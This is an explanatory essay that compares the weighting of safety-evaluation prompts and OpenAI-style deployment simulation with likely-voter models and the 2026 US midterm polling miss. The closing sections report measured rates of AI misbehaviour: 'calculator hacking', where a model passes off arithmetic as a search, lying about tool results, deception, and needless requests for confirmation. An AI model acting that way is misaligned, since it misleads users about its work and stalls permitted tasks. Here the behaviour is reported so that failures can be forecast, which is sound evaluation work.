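The most recent usage data for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It breaks them down by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants the model to do something, or is expressing a view or feeling. But it covers only individual accounts and leaves out enterprise use and Codex. OpenAI notes that it probably underrepresents business and technical use, so an evaluator who weighted prompts to match it would give agent tasks too little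 weight.

An earlier OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted more than a million chats into seven categories. The largest was practical guidance, at 28.3%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. The share of non-work use rose from about half in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so totals can go out of date quickly.

Totals also change from day to day. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also classified conversations in the Claude chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks, by what the model produced. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%.

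Agent work can also look rare or common depending on the unit a company counts. When someone uses Claude to write a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median session in the coding agent Claude Code has a single human prompt. Claude Code splits its work into many smaller requests to the model, and Anthropic (2026) explained in the March edition of its index that it labels these as distinct tasks. For example, if each chat contains five user messages and each agent session contains one, agents that account for 40% of sessions account for only 12% of messages.

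Even accurate totals may describe the wrong variables. OpenAI matches its categories of work to established lists of occupations and activities, which is useful to economists, but a category such as "writing" includes both thank-you notes and threatening letters. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones into clusters. These categories come from Claude's traffic, and an evaluator can't easily count the same clusters in WildChat.

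Evaluators would benefit more from totals for whatever predicts failure. These might include the share of turns with a tool call, the number of turns per conversation, and the share of messages that a moderation filter flags. A developer could publish these totals without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that could serve as a model. Three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results.

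Even with totals, the evaluator has to sort the public prompts into the same categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorted Australian conversations in WildChat this way, using classifier instructions and category definitions from earlier research on ChatGPT. It compared the results with OpenAI's Signals figures but did not use those figures for weighting, and it warns that the two sources may differ in users, period and classification.

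Small classification errors can badly distort a weighted estimate when one group is small and has a large weight. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a study of a company's own AI traffic, reports that its task classifier agreed with the human consensus in 90.6 to 99.6% of cases. If the evaluator's classifier in the worked example mislabels 5% of chats as agent tasks, the "agent" group will contain 4,750 chats as well as the 5,000 real agent tasks. The group's measured failure rate then falls from 200 to 107 per 100,000, and the weighted estimate falls from 86 to 49. Pollsters face the same kind of error when respondents misremember how they voted.

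### Empty and atypical categories

Now remove the 5,000 agent tasks from the public set. Their weight would be 0.40 / 0, which is undefined, and there is nothing to multiply by it anyway. The most the evaluator can write is

overall rate = 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × r

where r is the unknown failure rate on agent tasks. If r is zero, the overall rate is 6 per 100,000, and if r is 1,000, it is 406. More chats would not narrow this range at all.

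A multilevel regression, as in the Xbox study, can estimate results for some empty cells using data from related cells. But if the sample contains no agent tasks of any kind, the regression has no data for estimating the effect of giving the model tools.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes treating a comparison as "unsupported" when the target mix gives weight to a category in which one of the compared agents has no runs. The evaluator can then narrow the target and apply the result only to that narrower target. In the example, the evaluator could soundly report "10 failures per 100,000 chats" but not "10 failures per 100,000 prompts".

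Newer public data may not fill the gaps. A later release of WildChat extends to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. An evaluation of harassment or hate would therefore miss many of the most relevant prompts. If flagged conversations make up 5% of use and produce half of all harassing replies, the rate of harassing replies in the remaining conversations is about half the overall rate. The later months also contain large spikes of near-identical prompts, apparently sent by software, for tasks such as translation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoided most of these by using only conversations from before September 2024.

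A category can also have plenty of prompts that don't represent it well. If volunteers' agent tasks are simpler than other people's, the model might fail on 50 per 100,000 of them instead of 200. The weighted estimate would then be 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 50 = 26 per 100,000, when the true rate is 86. This is the prompt version of nonignorable nonresponse. Counting each task eight times gives agent work its proper share of the total, but the estimate still relies on tasks that are too easy.

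### What reweighting has achieved

Nobody appears to have published a study that weights a set of safety prompts to match measured use and then checks the estimate against failures after release. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried parts of this.

Reweighting works well when the researcher knows exactly how the sample differs from the target. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used 4,961 real sessions with coding agents to estimate an upper limit on the chance of meeting a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. In one experiment, short sessions were twice as likely to enter the sample as long ones. The researchers used weights to correct the imbalance, and the upper limit was still valid for the original mix of sessions. They knew each session's chance of selection because they had created the imbalance, just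 as pollsters know each household's chance in area sampling. By contrast, nobody knows how likely a given ChatGPT user was to be included in WildChat.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) compared a change in the mix of requests with a change within the categories. The first test used a system that answers only when it is sufficiently confident. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Weighting by the exact new mix restored this to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed. Weights based on the requests could not correct for this, so the researchers needed newly labelled examples.

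Weighting improves score estimates moderately. In a simulation where Huang knew the true target, it reduced the average error in four agents' estimated success rates from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) proposes predicting a model's score on new coding prompts without using categories, by weighting each old prompt by how typical it is of the new set. To use this method for safety, an evaluator would need a sample of the target prompts to compute the weights, and outside evaluators don't have one.

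Model rankings seem to depend less on the mix of prompts than scores do. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, for 15 models, which changed their scores but not their order. Huang compared every pair of the ten leading agents on a coding benchmark. The choice of weights mattered for only one of the 45 pairs, while 39 were too close to call.

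Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any problem in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly pick up common failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about severe ones. A developer deciding whether a failure is rare enough to release a model also needs to know the failure's rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

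### Prompts written by models

If a category has no prompts, an evaluator can ask a language model to write some. Some market researchers similarly use models to simulate survey respondents. In "silicon sampling", a model answers a survey in the role of, say, a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio, and the researcher repeats this for thousands of invented respondents.

The method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the answers such people would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that answers usually aren't random draws. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. Yet it could describe the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution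 at once.

The same thing happened with 100 real survey questions. Pooling the answers of simulated respondents gave a distance of 0.46 from the human results, meaning 46% of the answers would have had to change to match. Asking the model once for the overall distribution reduced this to 0.22. The training that teaches models to follow instructions seems to make them worse at sampling. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the error on simple sampling tasks rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 at the end.

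Simulated respondents can also be wrong as individuals even when the totals look right. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models on two American surveys. They measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated person's. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer independently from the human totals. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the human totals on every question helped, but they still did worse than a simple statistical model of how pairs of answers go together.

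Models also exaggerate differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real people, but up to about 67% among simulated respondents. Similarly, a model that writes prompts for an invented nurse might produce far too many questions about nursing and too few about the other things real nurses want help with, such as recipes and taxes.

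This evidence applies to prompts only indirectly. A survey question has a handful of possible answers, while a prompt can be anything, so returning 42 too often has no exact equivalent in prompt writing. Jang and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o and smaller models, and Kumagae and Kaneko found that some newer, larger models came closer to the human data. But studies that compare model-written requests with real ones also find large differences.

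Two of these studies concern systems that search a collection of documents before answering. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) estimated from model-written queries that more than 90% of requests needed extra processing by a language model, but the figure was 27.8% for real queries to the same service. Real queries averaged seven words and were often just a key phrase, while the model's queries were 10 to 20 words long. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that model-written questions were spread across the whole collection, while people repeatedly asked about the same few pages. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal, and a model never produces such questions if it derives each one from an existing document.

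*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers requests closer to those in a safety evaluation. It tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found that their behaviour differed greatly from that of real users. Combining simulators that behaved differently from each other matched real behaviour more closely than using either alone.

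Models describe distributions better than they sample from them, so an evaluator could have a model list the kinds of requests people make, estimate each kind's share, and then write prompts in those proportions. This would produce a quota sample. Even if the shares were right, the model would still choose the prompts within each quota, much as Gallup's interviewers chose which poor men over forty to question.

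Raking does not solve this either. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raked a set of model-written personas to official totals for three characteristics. This reduced the share of personas in the wrong combination of the three from 1.8% to 0.7%. Some error remained because raking corrects only the separate totals. Prompts vary in far more than three ways, most of which have no official totals.

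Model-written agent tasks can still show that a model is capable of a certain failure, but estimating the overall failure rate from them is much riskier. In the worked example, agent tasks contribute 80 of the 86 failures per 100,000, so nearly the whole estimate would depend on which tasks the task-writing model produced.

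## How do likely-voter models work, and what went wrong in 2026?

Pollsters weight their samples to match known totals, but before an election nobody knows the most important one, the make-up of the electorate. Some people who intend to vote will fall ill or lose interest, and others will decide to vote only on the day. Pollsters therefore have to estimate who will vote as well as whom they prefer, much as AI evaluators have to guess what people will ask a model before anyone has used it.

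Turnout can change a great deal between similar elections. About 37% of eligible Americans voted in the 2014 midterms and about 50% in 2018. Even if everyone who voted in 2014 had returned, they would have made up only three-quarters of the 2018 electorate.

Asking people whether they will vote only partly solves the problem, because many give the answer they hope will be true. Events after the interview can also change their plans, and AAPOR notes that published polls may affect turnout. Dimock adds that predicting who will vote is harder in midterms and primaries, when turnout is lower and people know less about the candidates.

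Mistakes about turnout make a poll biased only if voters and nonvoters have different preferences. If 54% of each group supports the Democrat, a pollster can be badly wrong about who will vote and still estimate the Democrat's share correctly.

### Cutoffs and probabilities

Paul Perry of Gallup developed the best-known likely-voter scale in the 1950s and 1960s. The Perry-Gallup scale uses about seven questions, such as how much thought people have given to the election, whether they know where their neighbours go to vote, how often they vote, and whether they plan to vote this time. Respondents get a point for each answer that suggests they will vote. The indirect questions help because most people say they plan to vote, including many who won't.

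The pollster then forecasts turnout. If the forecast is 60% of registered voters, the pollster keeps the 60% of respondents with the highest scores and drops the rest. This cutoff gives full weight to some respondents and none to others whose scores are almost the same.

A probabilistic model keeps everyone and weights each respondent by an estimated chance of voting. In an imaginary poll of 1,000 registered voters, the two methods might work with these figures:

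| Score | Respondents | Chance of voting | For the Democrat | For the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 600 | 80% | 312 | 288 |
| 3–5 | 200 | 40% | 120 | 80 |
| 0–2 | 200 | 20% | 120 | 80 |

Among all registered voters, the Democrat leads by 10.4 points. The chances of voting imply 480 + 80 + 40 = 600 voters, so both methods assume 60% turnout. The cutoff keeps only the top row:

lead = (312 − 288) / 600 = 4.0 points

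The probabilistic model uses all three:

Democrat = 0.8 × 312 + 0.4 × 120 + 0.2 × 120 = 321.6

Republican = 0.8 × 288 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 278.4

lead = (321.6 − 278.4) / 600 = 7.2 points

The two methods produce leads from the same answers that differ by more than 3 points. The cutoff excludes the lower two rows, although they supply a fifth of the expected voters, and it counts 120 people in the top row who will stay at home. Because it also discards interviews, its effective sample size is 600, compared with about 849 for the probabilistic poll by Kish's formula.

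Turnout probabilities help only if they are roughly right. Suppose the election excites people who usually stay at home, so that 70% of the middle row and 50% of the bottom row vote. The Democrat then wins by 9.3 points. The probabilistic poll understates that margin by 2.1 points and the cutoff poll understates it by 5.3.

### Using official voting records

American election officials keep records of who voted in each election, but not of whom they voted for. Companies such as L2, whose database Marist used, combine these records into national voter files. A pollster who samples from such a file can look up respondents' voting histories instead of relying on their memories.

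To turn that history into a probability, the pollster fits a model to an earlier election, using people whose answers and records are both available. A simple invented version might be

x = −2 + 2 × (voted in the last midterm) + 1.5 × (says "definitely" will vote)

chance of voting = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who voted last time and says "definitely" has an 82% chance. Someone who says "definitely" but did not vote last time has a 38% chance, and someone with neither has a 12% chance.

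Trusting habit more than stated intentions is sensible in most years. But this model gives an eager new voter less than half the weight of an equally eager regular voter. It is also unfair to young people, because someone who was 21 in November 2026 was too young to vote in the 2022 midterms. Pollsters can adjust for age, but they still have to assume that voting history will predict turnout as it did in the last election.

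In 2016, Pew Research Center published a test of several such models. Its researchers had surveyed registered voters before the 2014 midterms and later checked official records to see which of them had voted. Most of the models forecast the House vote better than counting every registered voter in the survey did. The most accurate models combined respondents' answers with their recorded voting history.

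The same year, the New York Times showed how much these choices matter by giving four teams of respected pollsters the raw data from its Florida poll of 867 likely voters. The teams differed in how they weighted the sample and identified likely voters, with some relying more on stated intentions and others on voting records. Three teams had Hillary Clinton ahead, by 4, 3 and 1 points, and the fourth had Donald Trump ahead by 1. The newspaper's own analysis had Clinton ahead by 1.

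Every team had the same respondents, so none of this 5-point spread came from chance in who was selected. Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, but one result isn't enough to tell which team had the best method.

### Better models and a changed map in 2024

AAPOR found that the accuracy of 2024 polls varied more with the type of likely-voter model than with most other choices of method. Among firms that completed its task force's survey, those that modelled turnout from several characteristics or screened voters by registration records had somewhat smaller errors than those that relied on simple questions about the chance of voting or made no attempt to identify likely voters. Firms that gave each respondent a probability of voting were also more accurate than those that sorted respondents into likely and unlikely voters.

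These differences don't prove that the models caused the improvement, since AAPOR found that the same firms also tended to use voter files and weight by party. Polls that drew their samples from voter files were sometimes slightly less accurate than others, possibly because their pollsters relied too much on the records or struggled to tell which new and irregular voters would turn out.

Most polls missed the shift in turnout from Biden's counties to Trump's, despite better models. Republican turnout surged in rural and exurban counties, while Democratic turnout fell in some urban centres. When the task force matched respondents in three national polls to their counties, it found too many from places that had voted heavily for Biden.

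Suppose half of all votes come from counties that favour the Democrat by 30 points, and half from counties that favour the Republican by 30, so the race is tied. If the Republican counties cast 51% of the votes instead, the Republican wins by 0.6 points. To overstate the Democratic margin by the full 2.7 points seen in 2024, polls would have had to assign 4.5% of the electorate to the wrong group of counties. AAPOR attributes a moderate share of the error to turnout, which seems plausible given these numbers.

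### How large was the miss in 2026?

Pollsters underestimated the Democrats in the midterms of November 3, 2026, after worrying that they might miss Republicans again. The final polling averages showed the Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote. By December 2, they led the vote by 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026), which takes its figure from the Cook Political Report's vote tracker.

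Polls correctly predicted that the Democrats would take the House in 2026, but underestimated the size of their victory. The polls had typically pointed to about 235 of the 435 seats (Kellner, *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, 2026). By November 22, the Democrats had won at least 258 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

Sources rank the miss differently, partly because they measured different things:

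| Source | Measure | Average miss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | House vote and individual races together | 3.5 points | Fourth largest since 1998 |
| Rothschild | National House vote | About 4 points | Similar to 2020, larger than 2016 and 2024 |
| Kellner | National House vote | About 5 points | Largest this century |

Morris looked at races with at least 95% of the vote counted and found that polls had typically missed by 2.8 points since 1998. The average error in 2026 was 3.3 points in Senate and House races and 3.2 in races for governor. The error of about 5 points in the national House vote was therefore unusually large, and ranking the year by that vote alone makes it look worse.

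Timing explains most of the gap between the other two. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026), Neal Rothschild of Axios compared the Silver Bulletin polling average of 8.9 points with an expected result of about 13. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) gave the same forecast two days after the election. By November 10, with more than 116 million votes counted, the Democrats' lead was 13.5 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). Kellner expected it to approach 14 because many of the remaining ballots were in heavily Democratic California. Measured against the December count, the Silver Bulletin average was off by 5.3 points.

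On that count, the error is larger than any average national error in AAPOR's series of presidential elections since 2000, the largest of which was 3.7 points too Democratic in 2020. But a House vote is made up of 435 separate contests, and Rothschild warns that comparing it with a presidential vote is imperfect.

Morris's claim that the polls overall had not underestimated Democrats since 2012 also needs qualifying. AAPOR found that polls overstated Republicans by 0.6 points in 2022, and Morris (2026), in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, had also described that year's error as being in the same direction. But an average error of 0.6 points is very small, and 2026 was the first large miss in this direction for many years.

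### Where the polls went wrong

The errors were very uneven across the country. Early counts in Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, give the following comparison with the final RealClearPolling averages:

| Race | Final average | Count on November 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | D +2.6 | D +12.1 | 9.5 |
| Texas, governor | R +2.3 | D +7.1 | 9.4 |
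| Georgia, Senate | D +8.6 | D +18.0 | 9.4 |
| North Carolina, Senate | D +11.0 | D +19.6 | 8.6 |
| Georgia, governor | D +0.3 | D +8.6 | 8.3 |
| South Carolina, Senate | R +2.6 | D +4.4 | 7.0 |
| Iowa, Senate | Tie | D +4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ohio, governor | D +4.5 | D +7.9 | 3.4 |

The polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race. The Georgia Senate polls were off by as much as the Texas governor polls, but the error was easier to overlook because the Democrat was already well ahead.

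Some pollsters were much more accurate than others. Based on votes counted by November 24, New York Times/Siena had an average error of 2.10 points across six close Senate races, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*. AtlasIntel's average error was 2.42 points across the same six races. YouGov averaged 3.98 points across five races, InsiderAdvantage 4.88 across four, and Emerson 7.15 across four. Every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat.

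The ranking is rough because the pollsters did not all cover the same races. InsiderAdvantage polled four races but not Texas, where each of the top three pollsters had its largest error. Without Texas, the average error falls to 1.5 points for Times/Siena and 1.7 for AtlasIntel. Even the most accurate pollsters therefore missed something in Texas that they mostly captured in Maine, Kansas and Ohio.

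### Three explanations

Analysts have proposed three main explanations for the national error, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Turnout models relied too heavily on voting history | Samples have the right political mix, but the models give too little weight to people who did vote |
| Weighting tied polls to the 2024 electorate | Likely voters include too many people who backed Trump in 2024, and polls weighted by past vote do worse than others |
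| Democrats or new Democratic supporters answered less often | Samples are too Republican even before the pollster applies a turnout model |

Morris favours the first. The evidence comes from polls that the newsletter *Strength In Numbers* ran with the survey firm Verasight. The pollsters weighted all adults so that their recalled 2024 vote matched the actual result, a 1.5-point win for Trump. But among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026, found that they had favoured her by about 5 points in 2024.

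In the September and October polls, the "definitely" group backed the Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the result. Support within each group also looked about right in the final poll:

| Vote in 2024 | "Definitely" voters in the poll, D–R | Actual voters in the Voter Poll, D–R |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9%–89% | 7%–91% |
| Harris | 97%–2% | 97%–2% |
| Did not vote | 70%–22% | 71%–25% |

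These figures show how strongly the result depended on who turned out. Suppose 10% of the 2026 electorate had not voted in 2024, 47.5% had voted for Harris and 42.5% for Trump. With the Voter Poll's preferences, the Democratic lead is

0.475 × 95 − 0.425 × 84 + 0.10 × 46 = 14.0 points

where 95, 84 and 46 are the leads within each group. Now keep every preference the same but give the returning voters the 2024 balance, with 44.25% for Harris and 45.75% for Trump:

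0.4425 × 95 − 0.4575 × 84 + 0.10 × 46 = 8.2 points

A poll could measure every group's preferences correctly and still be wrong by almost 6 points if the pollster assumed that Trump's and Harris's voters would return at the same rate. That is close to the actual miss, so turnout could account for the whole error, although this doesn't show that most pollsters made that assumption.

Morris also examined public polls and concludes that the likely-voter models that relied most on voting history appear to have been the most wrong. New and infrequent voters strongly favored the Democrats, according to *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026). A model that gave these voters less weight because they had rarely or never voted before would have understated the Democratic lead, as the cutoff did in the imaginary poll.

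One reason for caution is that Morris is judging the newsletter's own polls and chose the "definitely" group after the outcome was known. Stated intentions happened to work well in 2026, but AAPOR found that models built on them did worse in 2024. The Voter Poll is also a survey, so it can have its own nonresponse. In earlier elections, the Times/Siena poll estimated turnout partly from voting records. If it did so again in 2026, its good results suggest that the problem is how much weight a model gives to voting history, not whether it uses that history at all.

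### The case against the 2024 weights

The second explanation overlaps with the first. Weighting all adults by their 2024 vote gives each candidate's former supporters the right share of the public, whatever they do in 2026. The problem arises if the pollster also makes likely voters match the 2024 result, or uses a turnout model with much the same effect. According to Rothschild, the Washington Post warned in October that polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate could underestimate Democrats if turnout among Trump's voters collapsed.

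Misreported past votes may also have played a part. Some people who had voted for Trump in 2024 later said they had not, according to Morris's analysis in Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon* (2026). Past-vote weighting would then give extra weight to those who still admitted it, who are probably his more loyal supporters. Suppose the last election was tied and 4% of Trump's voters now support the Democrats and claim to have backed Harris. If nobody else changes sides, the Democrats lead by 4 points, but the weighted poll shows a tie.

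If this were the main cause, polls that weighted by 2024 vote should have missed by more than polls that did not. The *Strength In Numbers* poll weighted this way, and its final release put the Democrats 12 points ahead, which was closer to the result than the average poll. One poll can't settle the question, but it shows that a pollster could weight by past vote and avoid a large error. Morris and Nir still defend the method. The comparison by recalled vote can't rule out false memories, since voters in the Voter Poll may have misreported their 2024 vote in the same way.

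### Were Democrats missing from the samples?

Keeter found that Democrats were more willing to take surveys, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the nonresponse theory, that they were less willing. Pollsters' weights reduce the influence of any group that responds too often, but nonresponse would still cause an error if the Democrats or former Trump voters who answered were not typical of their groups.

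The *Strength In Numbers* data offer some evidence against this. If Trump voters who had switched sides were avoiding surveys, its poll should have found fewer of them than the Voter Poll did. It found slightly more (9% versus 7%), although the difference is within the margin of error.

Kellner, a British polling expert, finds larger errors when voters are grouped by age and race. Pre-election polls that published figures for under-30s gave the Democrats a lead of about 20 points in that group, while a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put it at 41. If under-30s cast 12% of the votes, that gap would make the polls' national Democratic lead about 2.5 points too low, roughly half the error. The polls also showed smaller Democratic leads than the Times analysis among Black voters (around 65 points versus 80) and Asian voters (around 20 versus 30).

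These gaps may help explain why the polls did so badly in Texas and the Carolinas. About 40% of Texans are Hispanic, twice the national share, and Black people make up a larger share of the population in both Carolinas than nationally. The gaps also fit the accuracy of AtlasIntel's final national poll, which showed a Democratic lead of 14.1 points. Kellner notes that AtlasIntel recruits respondents online in a way that resembles random-digit dialling and found about the right lead among under-30s. But AtlasIntel also understated the Democrats' support among minorities, and it missed the Texas Senate margin by 6.2 points.

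Kellner's figures don't separate errors caused by nonresponse from those caused by bad turnout models. Polls usually publish results for likely voters, so the reported lead among young people depends on which young people the model counted. A model based on voting history could remove or discount those who had rarely voted. If they leaned more Democratic than young people who vote regularly, the poll would understate the Democratic lead among young people even with a perfect sample. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need the individual responses from many polls, including those of people the models removed or discounted.

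Fake respondents are another possible cause. Before the election, Dimock warned that bogus answers in opt-in online polls particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. If fake respondents split evenly between the parties, they shrink the leading party's margin in that group. But about half of the respondents listed as under 30 would have to be fake to shrink a 41-point lead to 20, so this can hardly be the whole explanation for that group.

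On the evidence so far, turnout models are the most likely main cause of the polling error. Morris's data fit that explanation best, and the arithmetic shows that turnout models could produce an error of the size observed. Texas is the hardest result to explain with a purely national turnout error, because the best pollsters did well in several other close states. A surge of infrequent voters there might explain it, or the polls may have misjudged how Hispanic Texans would vote.

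### Correcting for the previous miss

After three presidential elections in which polls underestimated Republicans, many people were tempted to adjust the 2026 polls by hand. In August, the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published a chart showing that Senate polls in the previous four cycles had overestimated Democrats by about 6 points. About 70% of the August polls in those cycles had overestimated Democrats. Morris replied that predicting a poll's bias from past misses "only works until it doesn't".

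Such an adjustment would have made the final House average less accurate. Subtracting 2024's average error of 2.7 points from the Democrats' 8.9-point lead would have given a lead of 6.2 points. The actual margin was 14.2 points, so the adjustment would have increased the error from 5.3 points to 8.

A correction fitted to the last polling error helps only if the next error is similar. Weighting by education is less risky than a turnout model because it gives graduates their proper share of the sample whichever party they support. A turnout model learns from earlier elections which people vote. It can perform very well on old data, as some did in Pew's test, and still fail when a different kind of person becomes motivated to vote.

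The errors of 2024 and 2026 may have had the same source. In both years, pollsters seem to have given too little weight to people who had not voted before or voted only occasionally. Those people leaned Republican in 2024 and Democratic in 2026, so the polls underestimated Republicans the first time and Democrats the second. Finding a better way to estimate this group's turnout after 2024 would have prepared pollsters for 2026 better than simply shifting their numbers toward the Republicans.

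## Can evaluators predict what a new model will be asked?

Pollsters go wrong when the people who vote differ from those who voted last time. Deployment simulation carries a similar risk, because it uses conversations with the previous model in place of future conversations with the new one. A release can change who uses a model and for what. A better model attracts new users, and existing users try harder tasks once they learn it can do them. OpenAI describes this change in use as a major concern about the method.

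### Separating the prompts from the test environment

A forecast can miss because the old conversations were a poor guide to the new ones, or because the model behaved differently in the test than it does in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues separated these causes for GPT-5.4 by running another simulation after its release. This time, GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Each kind of failure then had three rates:

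| Rate | Conversations came from | GPT-5.4 replied in |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GPT-5.2 | The simulation |
| Rerun | GPT-5.4 | The simulation |
| Real rate | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT |

The forecast and the rerun differ only in the conversations, so the gap between them is the error from using old prompts. The rerun and the real rate differ only in the environment. The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real rate)

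The two errors can also cancel out. If the old conversations produce half as many failures as the new ones, and the simulation doubles the number, the forecast will be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast among the 20 categories would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which Williams and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

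If the failure rate for each kind of prompt stays the same, the overall failure rate can't grow by a larger factor than the share of the fastest-growing kind of prompt. For example, non-work use of ChatGPT rose from about half to 73% in a year. If a failure were twice as common outside work, this shift would raise its overall rate by only 15%. The limit is much looser when a kind of prompt used to be very rare, since a rise from 0.1% to 5% of prompts is a fiftyfold increase.

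The factor of 2.5 reflects more than changes in what users ask, because the older conversations also contain GPT-5.2's earlier replies and come from December and January instead of March. On the other hand, the researchers measured the real rates for only two weeks, starting a week after release. If users take months to discover what a new model can do, this test would miss most of the change.

### The calculator-hacking forecast

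The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with a browser tool and passes it off as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, down from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

If old prompts can explain a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must explain a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect most of the environment error arose because they generated the replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed. They don't identify the exact difference that suppressed calculator hacking, but a habit of misusing a tool could easily depend on how the system presents it. Other tool-related failures were easier to forecast. For lying about tools (misreporting or inventing their results), the forecast was 198.2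 and the real rate was 206.8.

The environment has probably improved. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 reply again to its own conversations and compared the resulting failure rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

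The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. That would be more reassuring if OpenAI had also shown that the new pipeline reproduces the behaviour in a model known to do it, such as GPT-5.4.

### Tools that depend on the outside world

A model often needs only the conversation to write a chat reply. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and their results depend on files, servers and web pages that may have changed since the session. If the simulation returns an implausible result early on, everything the agent does afterwards may be unrealistic.

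Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools and gave it aids such as the original session. Each aid alone made the simulation more realistic, and combining them helped further. With the original session, the imitating model can return the same result for the same command. It can also reproduce a temporary outage, which matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different route from the old one.

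With all the aids, the judge model took the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn. In later tests with a newer judge, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop may be due to a better judge rather than a worse simulation. The judge may also pick out the simulated session because a different model wrote it, even if the tool responses are perfect.

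A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rates, so comparing its rates with those in real use is a better test. When GPT-5.4 reran its own coding sessions, OpenAI found that the rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast more high-severity actions than for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, monitoring of its employees' use of the model then showed increases of similar size.

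This is encouraging evidence that the tools were realistic, but weaker evidence that old sessions can stand in for new ones. Some of the sampled sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar mixture. Including early use of the new model is a sensible way to reduce the error from old prompts, although OpenAI's employees use the models differently from its customers.

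### Forecasting no change

The simplest election forecast is that every state will vote as it did last time. In 2020, 45 of the 50 states voted for the same party as in 2016, but the other five decided the presidency. The equivalent forecast for a new model is that it will fail as often as the previous one. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Real rate |
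|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
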